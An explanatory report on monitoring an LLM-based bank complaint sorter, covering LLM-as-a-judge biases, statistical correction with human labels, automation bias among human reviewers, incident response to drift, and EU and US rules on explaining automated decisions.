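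Stronger models tend to be better judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated at 0.59 with experts' scores, slightly above the 0.57 between experts. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.43. On legal appeals, *AppellateGen* (2026) found a kappa of 0.45 between its judge and experts, though it checked only 50 cases.

A judge, like the bank's sorter, can do well on average and still do badly on some kinds of cases. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. If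 the bank checked its judge only on typical letters, it could miss a similar drop on unusual ones.

### Why judges make systematic errors

LLM judges respond to features that should not affect a grade. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists earlier findings that the order, length and sentiment of answers influence them. Li and colleagues add that judges can reward fluent text despite factual errors and treat an assertive tone as a sign of expertise. These faults matter more for the replies the bank drafts to customers than for one-word categories.

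Many judges also favour their own text, though the effect varies. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores models gave their own answers with the scores other judges gave the same answers. On one benchmark, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research linking this preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Even if the bank hides which model wrote a reply, the judge may still recognise the style.

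The bank's most serious problem is that the judge and the sorter may make the same mistakes. If both label the complaint as being about fees because it mentions £30, the judge will miss the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves.

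Using a judge from another provider helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with judges built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, and combining the two kinds brought only small gains. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a letter is in the right category.

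The judge can also drift, so the bank should keep rechecking it on a fixed set of human-labelled letters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warned in 2023 that scores for single answers are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Even a judge that never changes may become outdated as the models it grades improve, a problem that Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

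### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's grades for many cases with human labels for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to measure how far the judge's average is off, then subtract that error:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

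The judge's grade $f$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first average covers all $N$ cases. The second covers the $n$ cases that people also checked, and $y_j$ is their verdict.

Suppose the judge passes 96.0% of the day's letters. On 500 random letters that people also check, the judge passes 95.6% and people pass 93.2%. The judge's pass rate is 2.4 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the day is 96.0 − 2.4 = 93.6%.

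The correction works even if the judge is biased and nobody knows why it errs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail grades, the corrected estimate is right on average at any sample size.

Arawjo gives a simulated example in which the correction changes the conclusion. A developer tests instructions that make a chatbot write more plainly and briefly, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores. On a 25-point scale, it scores the plain version 0.08 points lower, which looks like a tie. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, the plain version is 1.43 points ahead.

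The judge can also show that a human sample was unrepresentative. In the Redpine study, experts compared two sets of answers to 22 questions and found that the answers' coverage differed by 24.9 points. The judge found a difference of 29.9 points on those 22 questions but only 10.0 on all 179, so the experts' sample had too many questions with large differences. Weighting the questions to correct for how they were chosen reduced the experts' estimate to 15.5 points. The 95% interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0, so there might have been no improvement.

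### When the correction saves labels

The saving depends on how closely the judge's grades follow people's, case by case. Suppose the 500 checked letters split as follows:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 460 | 6 |
| People fail | 18 | 16 |

Judge and people agree on 95.2% of the letters, but kappa is only 0.55 and the squared correlation, $\rho^2$, is 0.316. Arawjo uses this formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

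$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)} = \frac{500}{1 - 0.316 \times 0.95} \approx 714$$

The judge therefore saves the bank from labelling about 214 letters, or 11 hours of work, in exchange for grading 10,000 letters automatically.

The formula assumes the correction gives the judge the best possible weight. *PPI++* (2023) sets a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which gives the formula above. For these 500 letters, the best weight is about 0.66, which changes the estimate to 93.5%. With this adjustment, the method is essentially never less precise than human labels alone.

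Raw agreement is a poor measure of how many human labels a judge saves. A judge that passed every letter would agree with people 93.2% of the time and save no labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their main tests, savings were larger only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Savings can also be larger when grading is much easier than the task itself. For sorting letters, grading is about as hard as the task, because the judge also has to work out the right category.

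Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and not worth using below 0.2. The bank's judge falls in between. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each version being compared, and applying the correction even when agreement looks high. In one simulation, a strongly biased judge had a kappa of 0.81, but leaving out the correction led to false findings about 37% of the time.

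The correction works only if the checked letters are a random sample or are weighted to make up for how the bank chose them. The bank must also not use the same letters to improve the judge's prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method needs predictions made independently of the data used to correct them. If staff rewrite the prompt until the judge gets those 500 letters right, the measured error will be too small.

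A new sorting model also needs new labels, because the judge may grade its mistakes differently. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) scored judges by adding the share of right answers they passed to the share of wrong answers they failed, then subtracting 1. A score of 0 means the grades are uninformative. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one model's correction for both, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

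The method does not solve the problem of rare categories. To correct the judge's estimate of recall for discrimination, the bank still needs enough discrimination complaints labelled by people, and a random sample of 500 contains about five. The judge can help find more, because people rejected 16 of the 22 letters it failed. But they also rejected 18 of the letters it passed, more than half of all the errors in the sample, so the bank cannot send reviewers only the letters the judge failed.

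## How well do human reviewers catch errors, and what should follow an alarm?

So far, the bank has treated reviewers' verdicts as correct in its estimates. Reviewers who label letters without seeing the model's category make ordinary mistakes, which double labelling can measure. If they see the category first, it may sway their judgement through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should not. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag.

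The risk depends on when people review the system's output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls a system "human-in-the-loop" if a person reviews its output before deciding whether to use it, and "human-on-the-loop" if the system acts first and people check afterwards. The bank's sorter is human-on-the-loop because it files 10,000 letters a day and staff check a few hundred once they are filed. The replies it drafts are human-in-the-loop if an employee approves each one before it goes out.

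### Accepting wrong answers

People trained to question AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

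The other doctors had six good recommendations, which may explain part of the gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than a baseline.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

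Reviewers can also adopt a model's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

These experiments may overstate the problem in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found a much weaker effect or none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real clinics. Software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence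 that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show how many would have noticed a wrong one.

### Rejecting correct answers

People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model and found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources. The doctors with access may have dismissed correct suggestions, or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

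Wrongly changing correct answers can cancel out the benefit of review. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and $f$ the share of its correct answers that they wrongly change. Accuracy after review is

$$A = (1-e)(1-f) + e\,c$$

Suppose people reviewed all 10,000 letters and corrected half of the model's 600 errors. If they also changed 2% of the 9,400 correct categories, they would remove 300 errors and add 188. If they changed 4%, they would add 376, and the bank would have more errors than it had without the review. The more accurate the model is, the fewer wrong changes reviewers can make before they add more errors than they remove.

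### When explanations help

An explanation can make both right and wrong answers more persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a language model's answer to each. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
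|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources helped people tell them apart. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself.

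*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, partly because they rejected more than a third of its correct answers. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%, better than the model alone.

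*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain the difference. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem unaided. An LSAT question contains the text needed to check an argument, but readers have to look elsewhere to check a factual claim about South America's population. Being able to follow the steps may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists who saw explanations in different formats. LMU Klinikum's summary of the results (2026) singles out step-by-step explanations as useful for evaluating recommendations, and warns that short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence.

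The bank's reviewers have the letter in front of them, so the bank should give them evidence they can check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. Explanations from a language model made them faster but worse at spotting wrong answers. Showing relevant passages was a better compromise for simple checks, and showing the full document was better for complex ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations. For a disputed letter, the bank could highlight the sentence about the passport, show the relevant guideline beside it, and keep the rest of the letter visible.

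*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing people the model's uncertainty token by token led them to agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors.

### Rare errors and high confidence

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a large body of research showing that people become worse at detecting signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. If 31 of the 2,000 letters filed under "fees" are really about discrimination, a reviewer reads about 65 letters for each one, which takes more than three hours at three minutes a letter.

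*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a reply is correct.

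When the hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

The evidence about time pressure is less direct. In interviews before the experiment, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when in a hurry. In the experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, but some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect. In another experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when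 doing so took extra work.

### Remedies

Some of the best evidence supports warning reviewers about doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of deliberate errors with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which cue helped. A green light could also falsely reassure doctors if all the models make the same mistake.

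Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that such measures do not make people better at telling when to rely on the model, so people may also reject more correct answers. Withholding the answer often takes more time, according to *PaperTrail* (2026). The bank could hide the model's category from reviewers for its random samples, where it needs independent labels anyway, and for letters that may involve discrimination.

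Managers can plant errors by mixing cases with known mistakes into the normal work. Airport security software has long done this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans that staff check. The coding experiment suggests that encountering an error may sharpen attention briefly, though its participants knew that the checks had failed. Planted errors also let managers measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose the bank plants 20 misfiled letters in a month and reviewers find 13, or 65%. If they also find 26 real errors in the same batch, it probably contained about 40 real errors, provided the planted ones were as hard to spot as the real ones. With only 20 planted letters, the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 43% to 82%, so the bank should combine several months. It also has to remove the planted letters before any customer receives a reply.

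Showing people their results may also help. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice could explain some of that improvement.

Detection declines over a long watch, which is a reason to keep sessions short. This is only indirect evidence for rotating reviewers, and it does not show how much rotation would help people who check letters. One reason to give reviewers authority to overrule the model is practical. The annotation experiment suggests that staff will leave more errors uncorrected if accepting a category takes one click but changing it requires a form and a manager's approval.

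### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. The policies could therefore make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when something went wrong. Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

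Medicine relies heavily on the assumption Green disputes, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to BMJ (2026), US, European and international bodies all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The article calls this approach fragile because it expects clinicians who are already short of time and attention to oversee opaque algorithms while caring for patients.

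One response is that these failures call for better oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that a person can oversee a system effectively if they have the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly says that responsibilities and points of intervention must be explicit, and that riskier decisions need closer review. The evidence that experts do better on real tasks, and that warnings can help, supports this view, but it also supports Green's demand for proof. If the bank tells customers that a person checks every reply, it should know how many of the bad replies that person catches, because a reviewer who misses most of them is a poor reason to keep using the system.

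### What organisations do

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems, across 26 fields, relied mainly on human evaluation. The paper also compares two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other. A business therefore cannot work out from accuracy alone how many reviewers it will need.

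Human oversight seems to weaken after launch. Yesil's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system. Yesil does not give the review's title or authors, so its definition of formal oversight is hard to check. A hospital may also have had arrangements that its study did not mention. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) similarly found that most AI systems deployed in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

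Rao and colleagues' report for NIST draws on workshops whose participants included about 200 outside experts. Participants said that monitoring lacked standards, accurately labelled data, and baselines and thresholds for deciding when to act. They also found it hard to hire qualified staff and to expand human review as fast as the systems it covered. User feedback is an imperfect substitute. One participant expected pop-up surveys to get answers mainly from unhappy people. The report does not measure how common each problem is.

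### Responding to an alarm

Participants also told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what should happen after a monitor found an anomaly. For example, suppose an employee adds the line "If the customer disputes a charge, file under fees" to the bank's prompt, and the model now misses 40 discrimination complaints a day instead of 10. The bank estimates the number of missed complaints from the 100 flagged and 100 other letters that staff review each day. Its alarm goes off when the 20-day average passes 25, which takes about ten days.

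The bank must first confirm the alarm. Each missed complaint outside the flagged group counts as 94.4 in the estimate, so one wrong label can shift the 20-day average by almost 5. A second person should reread the letters behind the estimate without seeing the first reviewer's labels. Meanwhile, an engineer can rerun the regression set. If the sorter now gets 61 of the 100 discrimination letters right instead of 90, the fault is real and lies in the system.

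Customers should not have to wait while the bank looks for the cause. Staff can read all 500 letters that keywords or a second model flag each day. This takes 25 hours of work and could catch about 30 of the 40 missed complaints.

To find the layer at fault, engineers should change one thing at a time:

| Finding | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The model's raw responses include refusals or invalid categories | The provider's safety filter or the bank's software |
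| The hourly check detected a change | The provider's model or servers |
| The old prompt restores the earlier score | The bank's prompt |
| The old guidelines restore the earlier score | The documents that the system retrieves |
| The regression score has not fallen | New kinds of letters, or new rules for labelling them |

The old prompt brings the score back to 90, so the bank can end the fault by restoring that prompt. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends preparing a rollback plan before deployment. If the provider had caused the fault, the bank could have returned to an earlier snapshot, provided one was still available. Otherwise, it could have narrowed the sorter's job, for example by having people file every letter that both disputes a charge and mentions a refusal of service. Switching the sorter off would mean 500 hours of manual work a day.

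Restoring the prompt doesn't help customers whose letters have already gone to the wrong team. Over ten days, the sorter missed about 400 discrimination complaints. Running the restored version on the same letters should find about 300 of them, which people can check in 15 hours. It would probably miss the other 100 again, so staff need keyword searches or more sampling to find them. The bank should reopen the complaints it finds, tell the customers what happened and put right any harm. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes both communication and redress in its proposed framework for clinical AI. Staff should also correct the stored categories, because the bank may later train a model on them.

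The incident record should let someone who was not there reconstruct the fault. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system version, relevant inputs and outputs, and the reviewer's interpretation where it affected the decision. NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* also suggests keeping a register of AI tools that lists each tool's version, the people responsible and the date of the last review. The bank's record would include the added line, who approved it, how many customers it affected, and the ten days that passed before the alarm.

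The bank then has to ask why testing missed the fault. The regression set would have revealed it on the first day, but the employee considered the new line a minor change and skipped the test. The bank should require the test after every edit. It should also add some of the misfiled letters to the set, but report their results separately so that scores on the original 800 remain comparable.

### Owners and thresholds

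The following plan for the complaint sorter is illustrative. A real bank would set the thresholds based on its own records and the harm each kind of error causes.

| What the bank monitors | Owner | How often | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | Engineering lead | Hourly | Any detected change | Rerun the regression set that day |
| Regression set | Engineering lead | Weekly and after every edit | Fewer than 88 of 100 discrimination letters correct | Keep or restore the previous version |
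| Missed discrimination complaints | Head of the discrimination team | Daily | 20-day average above 25 | Send all flagged letters to people |
| Paired tests with customers' names | Compliance officer | Quarterly and after every model or prompt change | A significant difference between groups | Send affected kinds of letters to people and investigate |
| Planted errors | Head of quality | Every three months | Reviewers catch fewer than 42 of 60 | Shorten sessions and hide the model's category |
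| Changes to drafted replies | Customer service manager | Weekly | Staff change fewer than 1% or more than 15% | Have a second person read a sample |

Each owner needs the authority to make the first response to an alarm without waiting for a committee, and a deputy for when they are away. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the rate at which people override a system among the things to monitor. A very low rate could mean either that the replies are good or that staff have stopped reading them. The bank can find out which by planting a few bad replies.

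## What do laws and regulators require, and can a closed model meet it?

The bank set its own thresholds in its monitoring plan, but laws and regulators impose further duties that depend on how it uses a model. Few of these duties cover sorting complaints, but many more cover lending and hiring, where a wrong decision can leave someone without a home or a job.

None of the main rules in the EU and the United States requires a deployer to tell a customer how a model's weights produced an output. Most require a true account of the decision, or evidence that the organisation controls the process:

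| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Account of | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An organisation that makes a fully automated decision owes the person an explanation | The decision and the procedure behind it | In force |
| AI Act, Article 50 | A company that offers a chatbot must tell users it is AI | None, only disclosure | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | A deployer must oversee, monitor and log a high-risk system | The process | From 2 December 2027 for lending and hiring |
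| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer owes an affected person an explanation | The decision and the AI's part in it | In practice from 2 December 2027 for lending and hiring |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | A lender owes a refused applicant specific reasons | The decision | In force |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Supervisors advise banks on managing their models | The model and the process | In effect, but not binding, and excludes generative AI |

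### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Choosing which team reads a complaint probably has no such effect, but refusing a refund might. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

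The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should also receive the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor.

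The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

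That suggestion helps deployers of closed models, because they can find such counterfactuals with queries alone. But the word "actually" rules out merely plausible explanations. A model's own account of its reasons is often unfaithful, so a bank that passes it on cannot assume that it has met this standard.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. But a bank that uses a provider's closed model cannot hand over the provider's secrets, because it does not have them.

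A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an employee signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The Court has not said whether the same applies to a language model's summary of an applicant's documents, but a bank whose staff nearly always follow the summary should allow for that possibility. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so the bank should check the current text before designing its process.

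### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. These include credit assessment and employment, as National Law Review notes, but not sorting complaints. The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

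The Omnibus did not postpone the main transparency rules. As Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, companies that offer chatbots must now tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as AI-generated. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must help their employees understand AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

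Another change lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions appear to rule out sending customers' recorded ethnicity to a closed model's provider. The bank could instead keep those records on its own computers and match them with the model's results there, or use paired tests with invented names, which don't need the records.

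If the bank builds its own lending system around a closed model, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of that system under the AI Act, and would have duties in both roles. The company behind the model, which most discussions of language models call the "provider", is a supplier.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer of a high-risk AI system to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, keep logs for at least six months and inform the people it makes decisions about. Under the same article, a financial institution meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. VDE, a German technology association, adds that banks must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use high-risk AI to check creditworthiness.

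As the provider, the bank would have to design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. The bank would also need a plan for monitoring the system after launch. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, so companies will have considerable freedom in how they look for drift.

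The evidence on human reviewers gives good reason to ask for proof that oversight works, and naming an overseer does not provide it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends recording who reviews the system, what they are authorized to do, when they must intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 of the EU AI Act will often matter more to customers than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most high-risk uses, but only if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful and other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, a European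 consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must allow people to challenge a decision effectively.

A refused borrower probably cannot use Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems. According to a 2025 working document from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

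Even then, the Act will not cover every lending system, because it exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. If a provider replaced the model inside an exempt system, the change might be significant enough to end the exemption. A bank that did not know about the replacement could then be breaking the law.

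### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets a lender send these reasons with the refusal or on request. The lender must give the principal reasons, and stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

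The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in circulars of 2022 and 2023 that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm as an excuse for giving vague or inaccurate reasons. Circulars are only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. In November 2025, it proposed removing liability under Regulation B for neutral policies that harm one group more than another. Neither step removed the duty to give reasons, which is in the Act. A lender should therefore base its process on the Act and the regulation, and treat the circulars as a sign of how regulators have interpreted the law.

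### Liability for hiring tools

The leading US hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns who is liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025, the court allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

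Those rulings show that a vendor can face a lawsuit even when the employer makes the final hiring decision. The employer can still be liable too. The rulings did not find that the software discriminated. A company that only supplies a general-purpose model is further from the hiring decision than Workday, so a court might not treat it as the employer's agent.

### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

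US bank supervisors also expect banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, the main guidance since 2011. The new guidance covers testing models before use, monitoring them during use and comparing their outputs with real outcomes. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

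SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Under the guidance, banks should use their own risk management practices to choose controls for tools outside its scope.

The exclusion can apply to only part of a lending system. Suppose a language model extracts facts from an applicant's documents, and a statistical scorecard makes the decision. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model, even though the language model is more likely to misread a document.

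The guidance still contains a reasonable standard for closed models. Under that standard, a bank should validate a vendor's model and monitor its results even if the vendor withholds the model's code, data or method. A bank could voluntarily apply the same standard to a language model.

Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI. Later that year, it gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following the administration's terminology (OCC, 2026). The framework covers vendors, testing, monitoring and records, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. By that measure, a simple program that can send payments may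 need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Regulators have also begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for its examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. A bank therefore needs evidence of how it tests and monitors a language model, even though SR 26-2 does not cover language models.

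### Are people any easier to explain?

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argues that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What it explains |
|---|---|
| Process | What the AI did and what people did |
| Design | What the model is for and how it works in general |
| Data | What information went into the model and the decision |
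| Model | Which internal mechanisms produced the output |
| Rationale | Which factors mattered most |

A loan officer cannot give the equivalent of a model explanation, and the law does not require her to. She may not know how much her view of the economy affected her decision, or why she doubted that an applicant's second job would last. Debevoise concludes that process, data and rationale explanations are enough for most decisions, and that companies can already meet the standard people expect of human decision-makers.

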